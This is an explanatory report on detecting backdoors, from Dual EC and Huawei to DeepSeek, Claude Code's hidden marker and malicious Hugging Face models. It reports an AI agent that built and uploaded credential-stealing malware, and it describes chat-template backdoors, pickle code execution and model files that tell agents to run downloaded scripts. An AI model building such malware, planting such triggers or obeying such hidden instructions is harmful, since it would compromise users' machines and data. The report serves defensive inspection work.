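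In *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard* (Schneier on Security), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor". NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and kept the generator in the standard.

Three years earlier, in October 2004, John Kelsey of NIST had emailed Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was essentially the public key for a random private key. He wrote that Q could also have been derived by an open method that left little room for a secret, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" this idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. The NSA later told a standards committee that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". The emails became public only in 2014.

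In September 2013 the New York Times reported that classified memos leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered the weakness. The agency had written the standard and pushed it on the international standards body, and privately described the effort as "a challenge in finesse". In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. Cryptography Engineering's *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) noted that RSA had warned developers against using that default in September. RSA denied ever intending to weaken a product. NIST removed the generator from its standard in 2015.

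Nobody has published e, the secret number that would let its holder predict the output of the Dual_EC_DRBG generator. The case against the NSA rests on the memos, the emails, the payment and a mathematical result that explains why the agency would have wanted this generator. That is strong evidence, and most cryptographers accept it. The documents that identified the culprit and the motive came out six years after the mathematical result.

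### Juniper and the replaced point

In December 2015 the American manufacturer Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls, which many companies and governments used. One change let anyone who knew a hidden password log in as an administrator. Another let an eavesdropper decrypt traffic from the firewalls' virtual private networks, the encrypted links between offices.

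The second change involved Dual EC. Juniper had added the generator in 2008 with its own Q, whose origin it did not explain. It said that a second generator processed the output, which would have blocked Shumow and Ferguson's attack. A team led by the computer scientist Stephen Checkoway compared versions of the software and reported in 2016 that this protection had never worked, because a programming error made the firewall skip the second generator and send out Dual EC's raw output. The 2008 release had also lengthened one of the openly transmitted random numbers from 20 bytes to 32, just enough for the attack. When the researchers put their own Q into the firewall, they could decrypt its traffic.

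The comparison also showed that in 2012 someone had replaced Juniper's Q. They hardly needed to change anything else, because the rest of the mechanism was already there. This was much better technical evidence than cryptographers had in 2007, because an unauthorised person had altered a product that customers were using, and the change had little plausible purpose except to let whoever chose the new Q read the traffic.

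Investigators could not tell from the software who had made the 2012 change. In 2021 Bloomberg reported that Juniper had originally added Dual EC at the request of the US Department of Defense, and that the company's investigators blamed the 2012 change on a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people and an unpublished internal document, so the attribution is weaker than the finding that someone made the change. If the attribution is correct, hackers linked to one state took over a weakness that another state had promoted. Somebody other than Juniper took it over in any case, so the planners of a backdoor cannot count on being the only ones to use it.

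### Huawei and the British evaluation centre

Huawei allowed outsiders to examine its products for longer than any other company under similar suspicion. Western officials feared that China could use Huawei's equipment to spy on phone networks or shut them down. British operators had bought large amounts of it, so in 2010 Huawei and the British government set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances and took technical direction from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

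A parliamentary committee questioned in 2013 whether a centre staffed by Huawei could be independent. In response, the government set up an oversight board that included officials, operators and Huawei executives. The board published yearly reports from 2015. Auditors also checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters had interfered with the centre's work, and found no serious problem.

The centre had access to Huawei's source code, the instructions that programmers write and can read. A program called a compiler translates source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. To know that the reviewed code is the code in the network, an inspector has to compile it and check that the result matches the shipped binary. The centre struggled to do this because Huawei's build process was so complex and poorly controlled. This was part of the reason the board wrote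 in 2018 that it could give only limited assurance that Huawei's equipment posed no risk to national security. The centre later matched the binaries of some products, but the board still had no confidence that Huawei could produce matching builds reliably across its range.

A dishonest supplier could easily have used a mismatch of this kind to hide something, by showing inspectors clean code and shipping something else. But carelessness could also have caused it, and the inspectors found plenty of carelessness. The board's 2019 report described one mobile base station whose software contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. Some of these were old and had publicly known flaws. The board's 2020 report described a flaw in broadband equipment serious enough for British operators to take extraordinary measures, though the board had seen no sign that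 anyone had exploited it.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that chaired the board, said it did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. This judgement covered only the flaws the inspectors had found and did not certify the products as free of backdoors. The agencies behind Crypto AG had wanted their weaknesses to pass for mistakes, and a planted flaw would be easier to hide among many real mistakes. But an attacker who can use hundreds of accidental flaws has less need to plant another. Huawei accepted that its engineering had to improve and promised to spend $2 billion on it.

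Other allegations came from officials and journalists, and none of them produced a backdoor that outsiders could examine:

- In 2019 Bloomberg reported that Vodafone had found hidden backdoors in Huawei equipment in Italy about a decade earlier. Vodafone said that the main example was Telnet, a common remote-access function which engineers use for diagnosis, and that Huawei had fixed the problems. Huawei called them technical mistakes.
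- In February 2020 American officials told the Wall Street Journal that Huawei could secretly enter phone networks through the interfaces that operators must provide for police wiretaps. They gave few details. Huawei replied that only the operators control these interfaces.
- In 2021 Bloomberg reported, from former officials, that a Huawei software update had carried malicious code into an Australian network in 2012. Huawei denied it and said that nobody had shown it any evidence.

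Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which the New York Times and Der Spiegel described in 2014, show that the NSA had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters. The agency wanted to find out whether the company had links to the Chinese military and to learn how to use Huawei's equipment for its own spying. It has not published what it found.

Britain decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was that new American sanctions would force Huawei to change its chip suppliers, and British officials doubted that they could assess the new products. A decade of inspections has not settled whether Huawei's equipment contained a state backdoor. Sharma wrote in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (September 2026) that there was still no publicly confirmed case of a Huawei backdoor used for state espionage.

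### What the product shows and what the records show

Technical work was most useful in these cases when investigators could compare the suspect product with something else. Checkoway's team had earlier versions of Juniper's software, and Shumow and Ferguson could build a rigged generator and watch it fail. The Swiss signals office had only one foreign machine and its manual, and made no progress. A researcher who suspects an AI model would likewise benefit from comparing it with earlier versions, or with a copy the researcher has tampered with.

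Even excellent technical work did not establish who was responsible. An engineer can find a replaced constant in a file, but the file does not show who ordered the change. To learn that, investigators needed ownership or payment records, emails, or accounts from people who had taken part.

A long inspection that finds no backdoor is hard to interpret. The Swiss office reached an inconclusive verdict on a company that the CIA and the BND owned, so people who distrust Huawei can fairly point out that such a verdict doesn't clear a company. But an honest company with messy engineering would get the same verdict. Neither the Swiss nor the British inspectors could say how likely they were to catch a planted flaw.

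Inspectors of AI models have one advantage over HCSEC, because anyone who downloads a model has the exact weights that will run and doesn't need to match them to separate source code. Their disadvantage is greater, because nobody can read weights line by line as HCSEC's staff could read Huawei's code. Theorists have even described backdoors in neural networks that no practical test could detect.

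The proven cases are mainly American and West German, partly because of who leaked. Nobody has published a Chinese equivalent of the CIA's history or Snowden's collection, so we can't infer from the public record that Chinese agencies have done less. According to a fact sheet that GPDel received in 2007, many makers of cipher machines built in weaknesses for certain customers, and American intelligence and some of its allies were behind this. These precedents make it more plausible that a powerful state, whether China or the United States, would tamper with an AI model, but they are not evidence about any particular model.

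Some defences in these cases did not depend on finding a culprit. Shumow and Ferguson suggested that each user of Dual EC generate a fresh random Q, which would have made any secret about the official Q useless. GPDel believes that Crypto never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities, and considers it important that the authorities could check the machines they bought and even influence the design. Crypto's foreign customers mostly had to trust the company.

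## Inspecting hosted services, apps and network traffic

Anyone who uses an AI app can examine the part that runs on their own device, whereas Crypto AG's foreign customers could do little to check their machines. Analysts can usually establish what the app collects and where it sends the data, but they cannot see what happens to the data on the company's servers.

Outsiders have published this kind of analysis of DeepSeek's chatbot and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and in each case found something the company had not told its users. US officials later acted on such findings about DeepSeek, as Chinese officials did with Claude Code.

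### From the privacy terms to the recipient

An analyst starts with the privacy terms, which list the data the company collects, where it stores them and who else receives them. Lawyers tend to write these lists broadly. In early 2025 DeepSeek's policy included users' "keystroke patterns or rhythms", but the phrase didn't establish whether the app recorded them. The analyst also reads the terms alongside the product's permissions. *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, compares Anthropic's products this way. The web chat receives what users type and upload, while Claude Code can also read a project's code and the output of commands.

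Analysts next unpack the client software and read its code. A browser downloads a web page's code in readable form, although companies often scramble it. Phone apps and coding tools arrive as packaged files, which other programs can convert back into something close to the original code. In *How Claude Code actually works*, minzique extracts about 3,000 modules from each Claude Code release and searches them for server addresses, settings and hidden switches.

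Inspecting the code of one release does not show what later releases contain. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the full source code of Claude Code, about 500,000 lines in nearly 2,000 files, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Developers copied and studied it within hours. The hidden check that later caused the dispute reportedly first appeared in a version released two days after the leak, and nobody described it publicly for almost three months.

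Analysts also run the program on a test device that records which files it opens, what it writes and which other programs it starts. This can reveal behaviour that involves no network traffic. Antiy describes how the security researcher Alexander Hanff discovered in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mac app, Claude Desktop, had written configuration files into the folders of seven browsers without asking the user. These files let a browser extension start a program outside the browser's sandbox. The app created the folders even for browsers the user had not installed, and restored the files after the user deleted them. Antiy reproduced this behaviour but considered data theft unproven, and Anthropic later added a permission switch.

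The analyst intercepts the device's traffic to see what leaves it. Most apps encrypt their connections, so recording the traffic without decrypting it shows only the destination and the amount of data. To read the content, the analyst places a proxy, a program that relays traffic, between the app and the internet. A certificate installed on the test device makes it accept the proxy as the real server. The proxy decrypts each message, records it, encrypts it again and passes it on. Some apps accept only their own company's certificate, so the analyst has to alter the app first. Others encrypt the data a second time, so the analyst must also find the key in the app's code.

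Traffic from coding tools is often easier to inspect, because users can choose which server the tool contacts. minzique captured Claude Code's traffic by pointing it at their own server. However, according to Anthropic's *LLM gateway protocol*, one of the tool's checks contacts Anthropic's server directly, so it never appears in the logs of the user's chosen server. An analyst who wants to capture all of the tool's traffic therefore has to record traffic from the whole machine.

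Finally, the analyst identifies the recipient. Public registers show which company holds an internet address, but that company may only be renting out the computer behind it. For example, an address in Virginia can belong to a delivery network that relays the data to Beijing. Domain names, certificates and labels in the code help to narrow down who receives the data.

### What happens after the data arrives

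Traffic analysis covers only traffic to and from the server. An outsider cannot see how long the operator keeps a prompt, who reads it, or whether the operator passes it to another company or an intelligence agency. If the operator forwards data from its own servers, the user's device behaves as it did before.

Outsiders sometimes learn by accident what a hosted service stores. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone could open over the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chat histories. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it. The database showed that DeepSeek had stored chats in readable form, but not whether any Chinese agency had obtained them.

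A clean result also covers only the conditions the analyst tried. A website can send different code to different visitors, and an operator can turn on a feature for selected accounts. A test from Toronto may therefore miss something that happens to a user in Chengdu. Analysts reduce this problem by repeating the test with different locations, languages, phone numbers and time zones, but they have to guess which of these matter.

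A regulator can go further because it can question the company and demand records, though it still relies partly on the company's answers. South Korea's privacy regulator investigated DeepSeek this way and learned more about where prompts went than the published app analyses had shown.

### The China Mobile code on DeepSeek's website

In February 2025 the Canadian company Feroot Security reported that DeepSeek's web login page contained code linked to China Mobile, the state-owned phone company. *DeepSeek could send sensitive user information to Chinese state-owned telecoms company* (Tau, 2025) describes the finding and the checks that the Associated Press arranged. The browser downloads the code when a user logs in. After unscrambling the code, Feroot found that it appeared to collect detailed information about the user's device, a common practice known as fingerprinting. The code also contained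 links to China Mobile's identity-checking systems, including its online registry, CMPassport.com.

The news agency asked Serge Egelman of the University of California, Berkeley, and Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary to check this. Both confirmed the links in their own analysis. But neither they nor Feroot saw any data go to China Mobile when they tested logins from North America. They could not rule out that data was sent there for other users, and Reardon thought the code probably became active for some users or login methods. None of this work covered the mobile app.

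Code of this kind has an ordinary explanation. Chinese phone companies offer apps a service that confirms a customer's phone number, and a Chinese chatbot company has good reason to use it for customers in China. If that is the code's purpose, it would do nothing for someone logging in from Calgary with an email address. A researcher could test this by signing up with a China Mobile number and recording the traffic. Companies also often scramble login code to make it harder for bots to imitate, so the scrambling is weak evidence of a bad purpose.

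Feroot's chief executive, Ivan Tsarynny, said that it was "hard to believe that something like this was accidental". The code was probably deliberate, since developers do not connect a login page to a phone company by accident, but it could still serve only to log people in. DeepSeek and China Mobile did not answer the news agency's questions.

China Mobile is state-owned, which makes the finding more worrying than a link to an ordinary login company would be. American regulators barred it from operating in the United States in 2019 over its ties to the Chinese state. Even if data reached China Mobile, that would not show that an intelligence agency had asked for the code or used the data.

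### DeepSeek's iPhone app and the South Korean inquiry

NowSecure, the firm whose research the American order against DeepSeek cited, published its analysis of the iPhone app a day after the China Mobile report. It ran the app on real devices and found that DeepSeek had turned off Apple's default block on unencrypted connections throughout the app. During registration, the app sent some information about the device and its settings without encryption, so anyone on the route could read or change it. Where the app did its own encryption, it used triple DES, an outdated method, with a key written into the app. Such a key is the same for every user, so someone who extracts it once can use it against all of them. The app also stored login details insecurely on the phone.

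These flaws would help a thief on a hotel's wireless network as much as they would help a state. A company that wanted to give its government private access would have little reason to expose the same data to everyone else, especially as its own servers already receive users' prompts. The flaws look more like careless engineering. Someone may have left them in on purpose, but NowSecure's findings do not show this.

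NowSecure also found that the DeepSeek app sent data to servers of Volcano Engine (Volcengine), a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, which owns TikTok. This alone did not show that ByteDance employees could read the data, because a cloud company may only run the computers its customers use. Traffic analysis could not reveal what DeepSeek's contract with Volcano Engine allowed.

In January 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission wrote to DeepSeek to ask how the company handled personal data. In February, the commission announced that DeepSeek had suspended new downloads of its app in the country and had admitted to neglecting parts of South Korean privacy law. People who already had the app could keep using it.

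On 24 April, the commission reported that when DeepSeek launched in South Korea in January, it had transferred personal data to several companies in China and the United States without users' consent and without disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy. It also found that Volcano Engine had received information about users' devices, networks and apps, as well as the text of their prompts. Prompts can reveal much more than the device data that NowSecure had seen unencrypted, such as a medical question or a company's plans.

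DeepSeek told the commission that it used Volcano Engine to improve security and the user experience. It said the firm was a separate legal entity from ByteDance and the data was used only to run and improve the service. The commission considered it unnecessary to send prompts to Volcano Engine. DeepSeek said it had stopped doing so on 10 April, and the commission told it to have Volcano Engine delete the prompts already received. DeepSeek also published a Korean-language privacy policy and let users opt out of having their prompts used for training. The app returned to South Korean app stores on 28 April.

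DeepSeek's own admissions establish that it sent prompts to another Chinese company without telling users. This is stronger evidence than the China Mobile code, where nobody saw a transfer. The commission did not report that the Chinese government had received the prompts. To know whether the transfers stopped, outsiders have to rely on DeepSeek's word and the regulator's checks, because DeepSeek's servers could forward prompts to Volcano Engine without the app contacting it.

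### The hidden marker in Claude Code

At the end of June 2026, a web developer who writes as Thereallo examined the copy of Claude Code on their own computer. Before it sends a user's request, Claude Code adds background information for the model, including the line "Today's date is 2026-06-30." *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026) describes a function that could change the apostrophe and hyphens in that line to carry information about the user's setup. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent.

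The check ran only if the user had told Claude Code to contact a server other than Anthropic's. According to Schmalbach's *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, that server might be a company's own gateway, a program on the user's machine, or a service run by a business that resells access to Claude. A developer in Shanghai who reached Anthropic's normal address through a VPN would not have activated the check.

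If the check ran, it first looked at the computer's time zone. If this was Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi, the function wrote the date with slashes, as 2026/06/30. It then compared the server's name with a hidden list of domains and a shorter list of keywords, such as "deepseek", "moonshot" and "zhipu", which are names of Chinese AI companies. The result determined the apostrophe:

| Server's name | Character in "Today's" | Its number in Unicode, the standard list of characters |
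|---|---|---|
| On neither list | Ordinary apostrophe | U+0027 |
| On the domain list | Right quotation mark | U+2019 |
| Contains a keyword | Modifier apostrophe | U+02BC |
| On both lists | Modifier prime | U+02B9 |

Four apostrophe characters and two date formats give eight combinations, or three bits of information, so the marker could not carry a file, a password or even the name of the server. It also classified the user's setup rather crudely. Hong Kong has its own time zone, so a computer set to it would not get the date format with slashes. The domain list included the ending "cn", so it matched any server with a Chinese national domain, including a foreign company's gateway in China.

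Anthropic had also disguised the lists, so searching the program for "deepseek" would not have found the hidden copy. The developers had combined each character's number with 91 using XOR, an operation that compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. This turns the letter "d", which is 100, into 63, a question mark. Applying XOR with 91 again turns 63 back into 100. The program then stored the disguised text in another common text encoding. An analyst could still recover the lists by reading the function that decodes them.

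Thereallo also checked the program's digital signature, which confirmed that Anthropic had issued it and that nobody had altered the copy before Thereallo downloaded it. The settings on Thereallo's machine would have produced the normal date line, so the finding rests on the code and not on a marked request from that machine. However, the code is short and it is clear what it would do. Antiy reports that one of its teams found the same detection logic in its own analysis.

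A user who watched the traffic could easily have missed the marker. The punctuation looks almost the same in most programming fonts, and Antiy notes that some logging systems convert similar characters to one standard form, which would erase the difference. An analyst in London who routed the traffic through their own computer would have triggered the check but still seen the normal line, because neither the time zone nor the server's name would have matched. To find the marker, someone had to read the code, or run the tool with a Chinese time zone and compare the character codes.

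### Where the marker went, and why Anthropic added it

The marked request went first to the server the user had chosen. Anthropic would receive the marker if that server belonged to a reseller who passed requests on unchanged, but might never see it if the server answered with another company's model. DeepSeek, for instance, offers an address that accepts requests from Claude Code and answers them with DeepSeek's model, so a request to that address would have carried a marker for Chinese AI companies to DeepSeek.

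The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* credits a Reddit user, LegitMichel777, with first exposing the feature. That user traced it to version 2.1.91, released on 2 April, and noted that Anthropic had left it out of the release notes. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, confirmed the feature on X. He called it an experiment the company had launched in March against "unauthorized resellers" and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. He said the team had since found stronger protections and would remove the code in the next day's release.

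His account fits what the code looked for, since the hidden list included many resellers' domains. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but *China Says It Has Found Security Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Claude Code* (Huang) reports that Chinese engineers often use it through proxies abroad, sometimes at their employers' expense. Resellers have sold subscriptions that can cost $100 a month for as little as $12, according to *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026). Anthropic had also accused several Chinese developers of distilling its models. The company therefore had a commercial motive to detect such use.

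His explanation only makes sense if Anthropic's servers could read the marker, but he did not say what Anthropic did when it found one. It might have recorded the marker, closed the account or used the marker to study resellers. Thereallo assumed that Anthropic read the marker on its servers, and Antiy concluded that outsiders could not verify this. The model also received the altered sentence, so its answers could have depended on the marker, but nobody has shown that they did.

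Anthropic could argue that publishing the check would have warned the resellers it wanted to catch. Secrecy has some value against abuse, and many companies keep their fraud checks confidential. Thereallo argued that a serious adversary could defeat the marker by changing the server's name or the time zone, so it would mostly catch ordinary developers with unusual setups, and that an openly documented field could have sent the same information. The disagreement is mainly about how many resellers had not noticed the check before June, and Anthropic has not published a figure.

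### Spyware, backdoor or neither

China's industry ministry issued its "security backdoor" warning through the National Vulnerability Database on 8 July. The warning covered Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 and concerned users' location and "identity-related identifiers", according to Business Standard's *China asks users to update Claude Code over 'backdoor' security risk* (2026). The ministry told users to uninstall those versions or install a newer one without the code. Anthropic had released newer versions by then, and the advice to upgrade implies that the ministry accepted that the code was gone.

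The warning was accurate about a hidden monitoring function but made it sound broader than it is in the published code. A time zone is only a rough sign of location. Thereallo's code does not put a name or an account number into the marker, although Claude Code can add the user's email address to the same background information in plain text. Anthropic's servers could then connect a marker with an account. The database may have meant this, but reports of its statement, such as Global Times' *China issues warning over backdoor security risks in Anthropic's AI coding tool*, do not specify which identifiers it meant.

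*Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026) reports Anthropic's response that people in China were never supposed to use Claude Code. This may be a fair answer to someone who broke the terms, but it does not address the complaint about secrecy. The check could also affect permitted users elsewhere, such as a developer in Singapore whose employer used a gateway with a Chinese domain.

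eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* (2026) reports that the company disputes the word "backdoor". McCann (2026), in *China Calls Claude Code a Security Risk Amid Deepening Anthropic-Alibaba Dispute*, similarly reports that it denied adding spyware or a backdoor for espionage. Neither quotes Anthropic's own words on the label. eWeek adds that no public independent audit has shown that the mechanism could control a computer, run arbitrary code or steal source code.

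Antiy's judgement was more careful than the Chinese database's warning might suggest. It rated the evidence for the hidden check as moderate to high, and the evidence for spyware or code theft as insufficient. It considered "spyware" the wrong term and preferred "backdoor risk", because the tool combined a concealed signal that users could not audit with extensive access to their computers. Antiy says it writes from the standpoint of China's national security interests, and it harshly criticises Anthropic's ties to the American government. This makes its rejection of "spyware" more persuasive, because the stronger charge would have suited its argument.

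Whether the feature counts as a backdoor depends partly on the definition. It was deliberate and hidden, and it changed Claude Code's behaviour under conditions Anthropic had chosen, so it fits a literal reading of the definition of a backdoor that changes behaviour. But it changed only a few characters of punctuation and gave Anthropic no new way into the computer, so it does not meet NIST's narrower definition, which requires a way of gaining access. "Covert marker" is a better term because it describes what the code did without suggesting more.

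Antiy notes that Anthropic's privacy policy already listed the time zone among the technical data that the company receives automatically. But Anthropic had not disclosed the hidden lists, the marker or how it would use the result. A customer who had read the whole policy would still not have known that the date line contained information about their choice of server.

### DeepSeek and Claude Code compared

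The same questions give different answers for each finding, so it makes little sense to ask which company's product "has the backdoor".

| Finding | What was present | Concealment | Who received data | State involvement shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's web login | Code linked to China Mobile | Scrambled code | Nobody observed a transfer | A state-owned company's systems, but no order or use by an agency |
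| DeepSeek's transfers from South Korea | Transfers of prompts and device data | Missing from the privacy policy | Volcano Engine and other companies | None |
| Claude Code | A check that marked some requests | Disguised lists and nearly invisible punctuation | The user's chosen server, and Anthropic if that server forwarded the request | None |

Anthropic did the most to conceal its feature. It disguised the lists and put the result where users would not notice it, and one of its engineers confirmed that the feature was intentional. DeepSeek's undisclosed transfers involved far more revealing data, because a prompt can contain anything a user types. The transfers matter more to a company worried about trade secrets, but someone deciding whether to trust a developer's other statements may care just as much about the concealment.

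Critics on both sides link these findings to a government by association. China Mobile belongs to the Chinese state, and Antiy points to Anthropic's work with American defence and intelligence agencies. Both governments can also legally demand data from companies in their jurisdiction. But nobody has published an order to add the China Mobile code or the Claude Code marker, or a record of an agency receiving data through either. Feroot's finding has the closer link to a state, but only through China Mobile's ownership, and unlike with the Claude Code marker, nobody observed a transfer.

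## Inspecting downloaded model files and tracing their origin

A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers has to trust the model's files, but it does not have to send its prompts to a provider such as DeepSeek or Anthropic. Apart from the weights, most of these files are short enough for a person to read, so a careful company can check much more than a user of a hosted service can.

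### What a download contains

Models on Hugging Face usually come as a folder of files.

| Part | What it does | What someone could hide in it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Supply the numbers for the model's calculations | Trained behaviour and, in some formats, program code |
| Configuration | Gives the model's dimensions and names the code that builds it | A pointer to malicious code |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into fragments and gives each a number | Changes to the text that the model receives |
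| Prompt template | Arranges a conversation in the form the model expects | Extra instructions to the model |
| Custom code (in some downloads) | Builds designs that standard software does not support | Any program |

Many people download a repackaged version of a model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers usually publish full-precision weights, and other people then round the numbers so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Most of these smaller versions use GGUF, a format that packs the weights, tokenizer, settings and template into one file. Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026. Someone who runs "DeepSeek" on a laptop may therefore be using a file made by someone outside the company.

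### Pickle, safetensors and custom code

Python, the language most AI developers use, has a built-in format called pickle for saving data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding whatever the programmer saved. One instruction can import a function from any installed Python library, and another can call that function with values from the file. An ordinary model file uses these instructions to call a function that arranges numbers into tables. An attacker can substitute a function that passes a command to the operating system. The command runs while Python opens the file, before anyone has typed a prompt.

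Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 to prevent model files from running code when they are loaded. A safetensors file has a header listing the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so the loading program has nothing to execute.

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9 per cent of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained pickle files in March 2025. PyTorch, the main library for building models, has a restricted loader that accepts only a short list of functions. But the loader rejected models in 15.4 per cent of the 1,426 pickle-only repositories that the researchers checked, and some libraries switch it off so that their models will load. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) got malicious files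 past this loader and past the scanners of several model-sharing platforms, so it is safer to refuse pickle files than to scan them.

Safetensors protects only the weights file. If a user turns on the "trust_remote_code" setting in Hugging Face's software for running models, the software can run Python files from the model's repository with the user's own permissions. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) found in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* that many developers wrongly thought the setting only let the software read descriptive information about the model.

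Developers have a good reason to include code, because a new design may need calculations that the standard software lacks. DeepSeek's R1 repository contains such code. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, 1.74 per cent of the total. They worked out which files would run during loading, scanned them, and found a lot of careless programming but no clear malware. Their malware scanner flagged 2,562 of these repositories, but 83 per cent of its matches were for the signature of a 3D graphics format. The count of suspicious files that Fedasiuk cited may include many false alarms of this kind.

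### Hidden instructions and hidden branches

A language model receives a conversation as one continuous text, and a prompt template adds the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. The template is also a program. In a GGUF file, it runs at every request and can contain conditions.

Fogel and colleagues altered templates so that a chosen phrase in the user's request added a hidden instruction for the model. They tested 18 models. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90 to 15 per cent when the request contained the phrase, and they measured no loss when it didn't. The altered template works as a backdoor, with the phrase as its trigger and the hidden instruction as its payload, but the model's weights are unchanged. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the altered files.

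Templates are much easier to check than weights. The researchers' change took fewer than ten lines, which a buyer can find by comparing the template with the one on the original developer's page. But companies often customise templates for legitimate reasons, so someone has to read the differences.

The structure of a model, meaning the sequence of calculations that uses the weights, can also contain a backdoor. Suppose a camera at a gate uses a model to recognise staff, and someone adds a side branch that detects a checkerboard pattern in the picture. For ordinary pictures, the branch adds zero to the model's result. If the pattern appears, the branch adds a number large enough to override the result, and the gate opens.

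Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, showed that a backdoor of this type can survive when the buyer retrains the model from scratch. Retraining replaces the weights, but the branch can use fixed arithmetic that has no weights. In a study cited in the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), only 37 per cent of professional reviewers noticed an added branch.

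An attacker can add a branch most easily through custom code or a file format that stores the model's calculations along with its weights. If a buyer loads safetensors weights into standard software, that software supplies the model's structure, so the attacker would have to tamper with the software to add a branch.

### Who uploads malicious files

Pradhan and colleagues cite two earlier scans of Hugging Face. One found 91 malicious models among about 760,000, and the other found 14 among 12,793. The second rate is about nine times the first, probably because the researchers chose and checked the models differently. Neither figure measures the risk that a well-known model downloaded from its developer's page is malicious.

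In November 2026 the security firm Malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and reported five malicious GGUF models. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), they came from two accounts and had 2,428 downloads. One account had attached a Windows spying program to the end of two model files, after the weights, in a part that the software that runs models does not read. On 26 November it changed the template so that every answer began with a command to unpack and start the program. The other account's three models targeted agents that could run commands, and instructed them to download and run a script.

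*免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, 黃's article for the Hong Kong news site HK01, reports that both accounts were newly registered. Hugging Face had removed the models by 29 November.

Other uploaders used famous names. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI model's page that came with a password stealer. The page showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated the number. Researchers linked it to six more repositories, one of which used the name DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so anyone whose passwords were stolen through that download could easily have blamed DeepSeek.

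The security company JFrog found a fake Llama model that stole credentials when a user loaded it with `trust_remote_code` enabled. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that an AI agent had built and uploaded the model, which first stole credentials from the agent's own machine. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two pickle files that Hugging Face's scanner had missed. They opened a remote connection to a fixed address but appeared to be a test of a new technique.

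None of the malicious files in these four cases came from the account of an established AI developer, Chinese or American. A developer could still publish a malicious file, or an attacker could take over its account. But most of the known cases are ordinary crimes by strangers, and banning models from one country would do little to stop them.

### An inspection in six steps

1. **Fix the version and check its hashes and signatures.** A matching hash shows that the buyer has the file the publisher posted, and a valid signature shows who approved it. Neither shows that the publisher is honest. Fogel and colleagues note that GGUF files circulate without signatures, so a cautious buyer downloads the developer's own weights and converts them. The template change of 26 November shows why a check of one version does not cover an update.
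2. **Refuse formats that can run code.** If a model exists only as a pickle file, the buyer can convert it to safetensors on a disposable machine that holds nothing worth stealing.
3. **Read the configuration, custom code and template.** Malspark has published a free tool, gguf-radar, that looks for extra data after the weights and for suspicious template instructions without running the model.
4. **Rebuild the model in independent software.** Several widely used programs have their own versions of the common designs, so the tester can leave the repository's code out. The tester gives both versions the same prompts and compares the scores for each possible next word. Rounding causes tiny differences. A large difference on a few prompts could come from a hidden branch, or from a mistake in one of the programs.
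5. **Run it on a machine with no network.** The tester removes the network connection, adds decoy documents and passwords, and gives the model the kind of work it will do in practice.
6. **Log attempted connections.** The operating system can record which program asked for a connection and to what address, even when the attempt fails. Some attempts are innocent. Hugging Face's software, for example, normally checks for newer versions of a file. A second run with a trusted model in the same software shows which attempts are routine.

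A clean result shows that these files, run in this software, did not try to contact another computer during the test. That is good evidence against a model that makes contact every time it starts, but weaker evidence against malware that delays its activity or detects that it is being tested. The password stealer in the fake OpenAI repository checked whether it was running in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers often use, so it is important to read the code before running it.

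The inspection is least informative about the weights, because the tester may never type the input that triggers a behavior trained into them. Rounding the weights can also change what a model does, so the tester should use the same version that the buyer will deploy.

### Whether a self-hosted model can send data home

Pierre Baque, who runs the design-software company Neural Concept, told Nikkei Asia, "The Chinese cannot spy on you through a model that you host."

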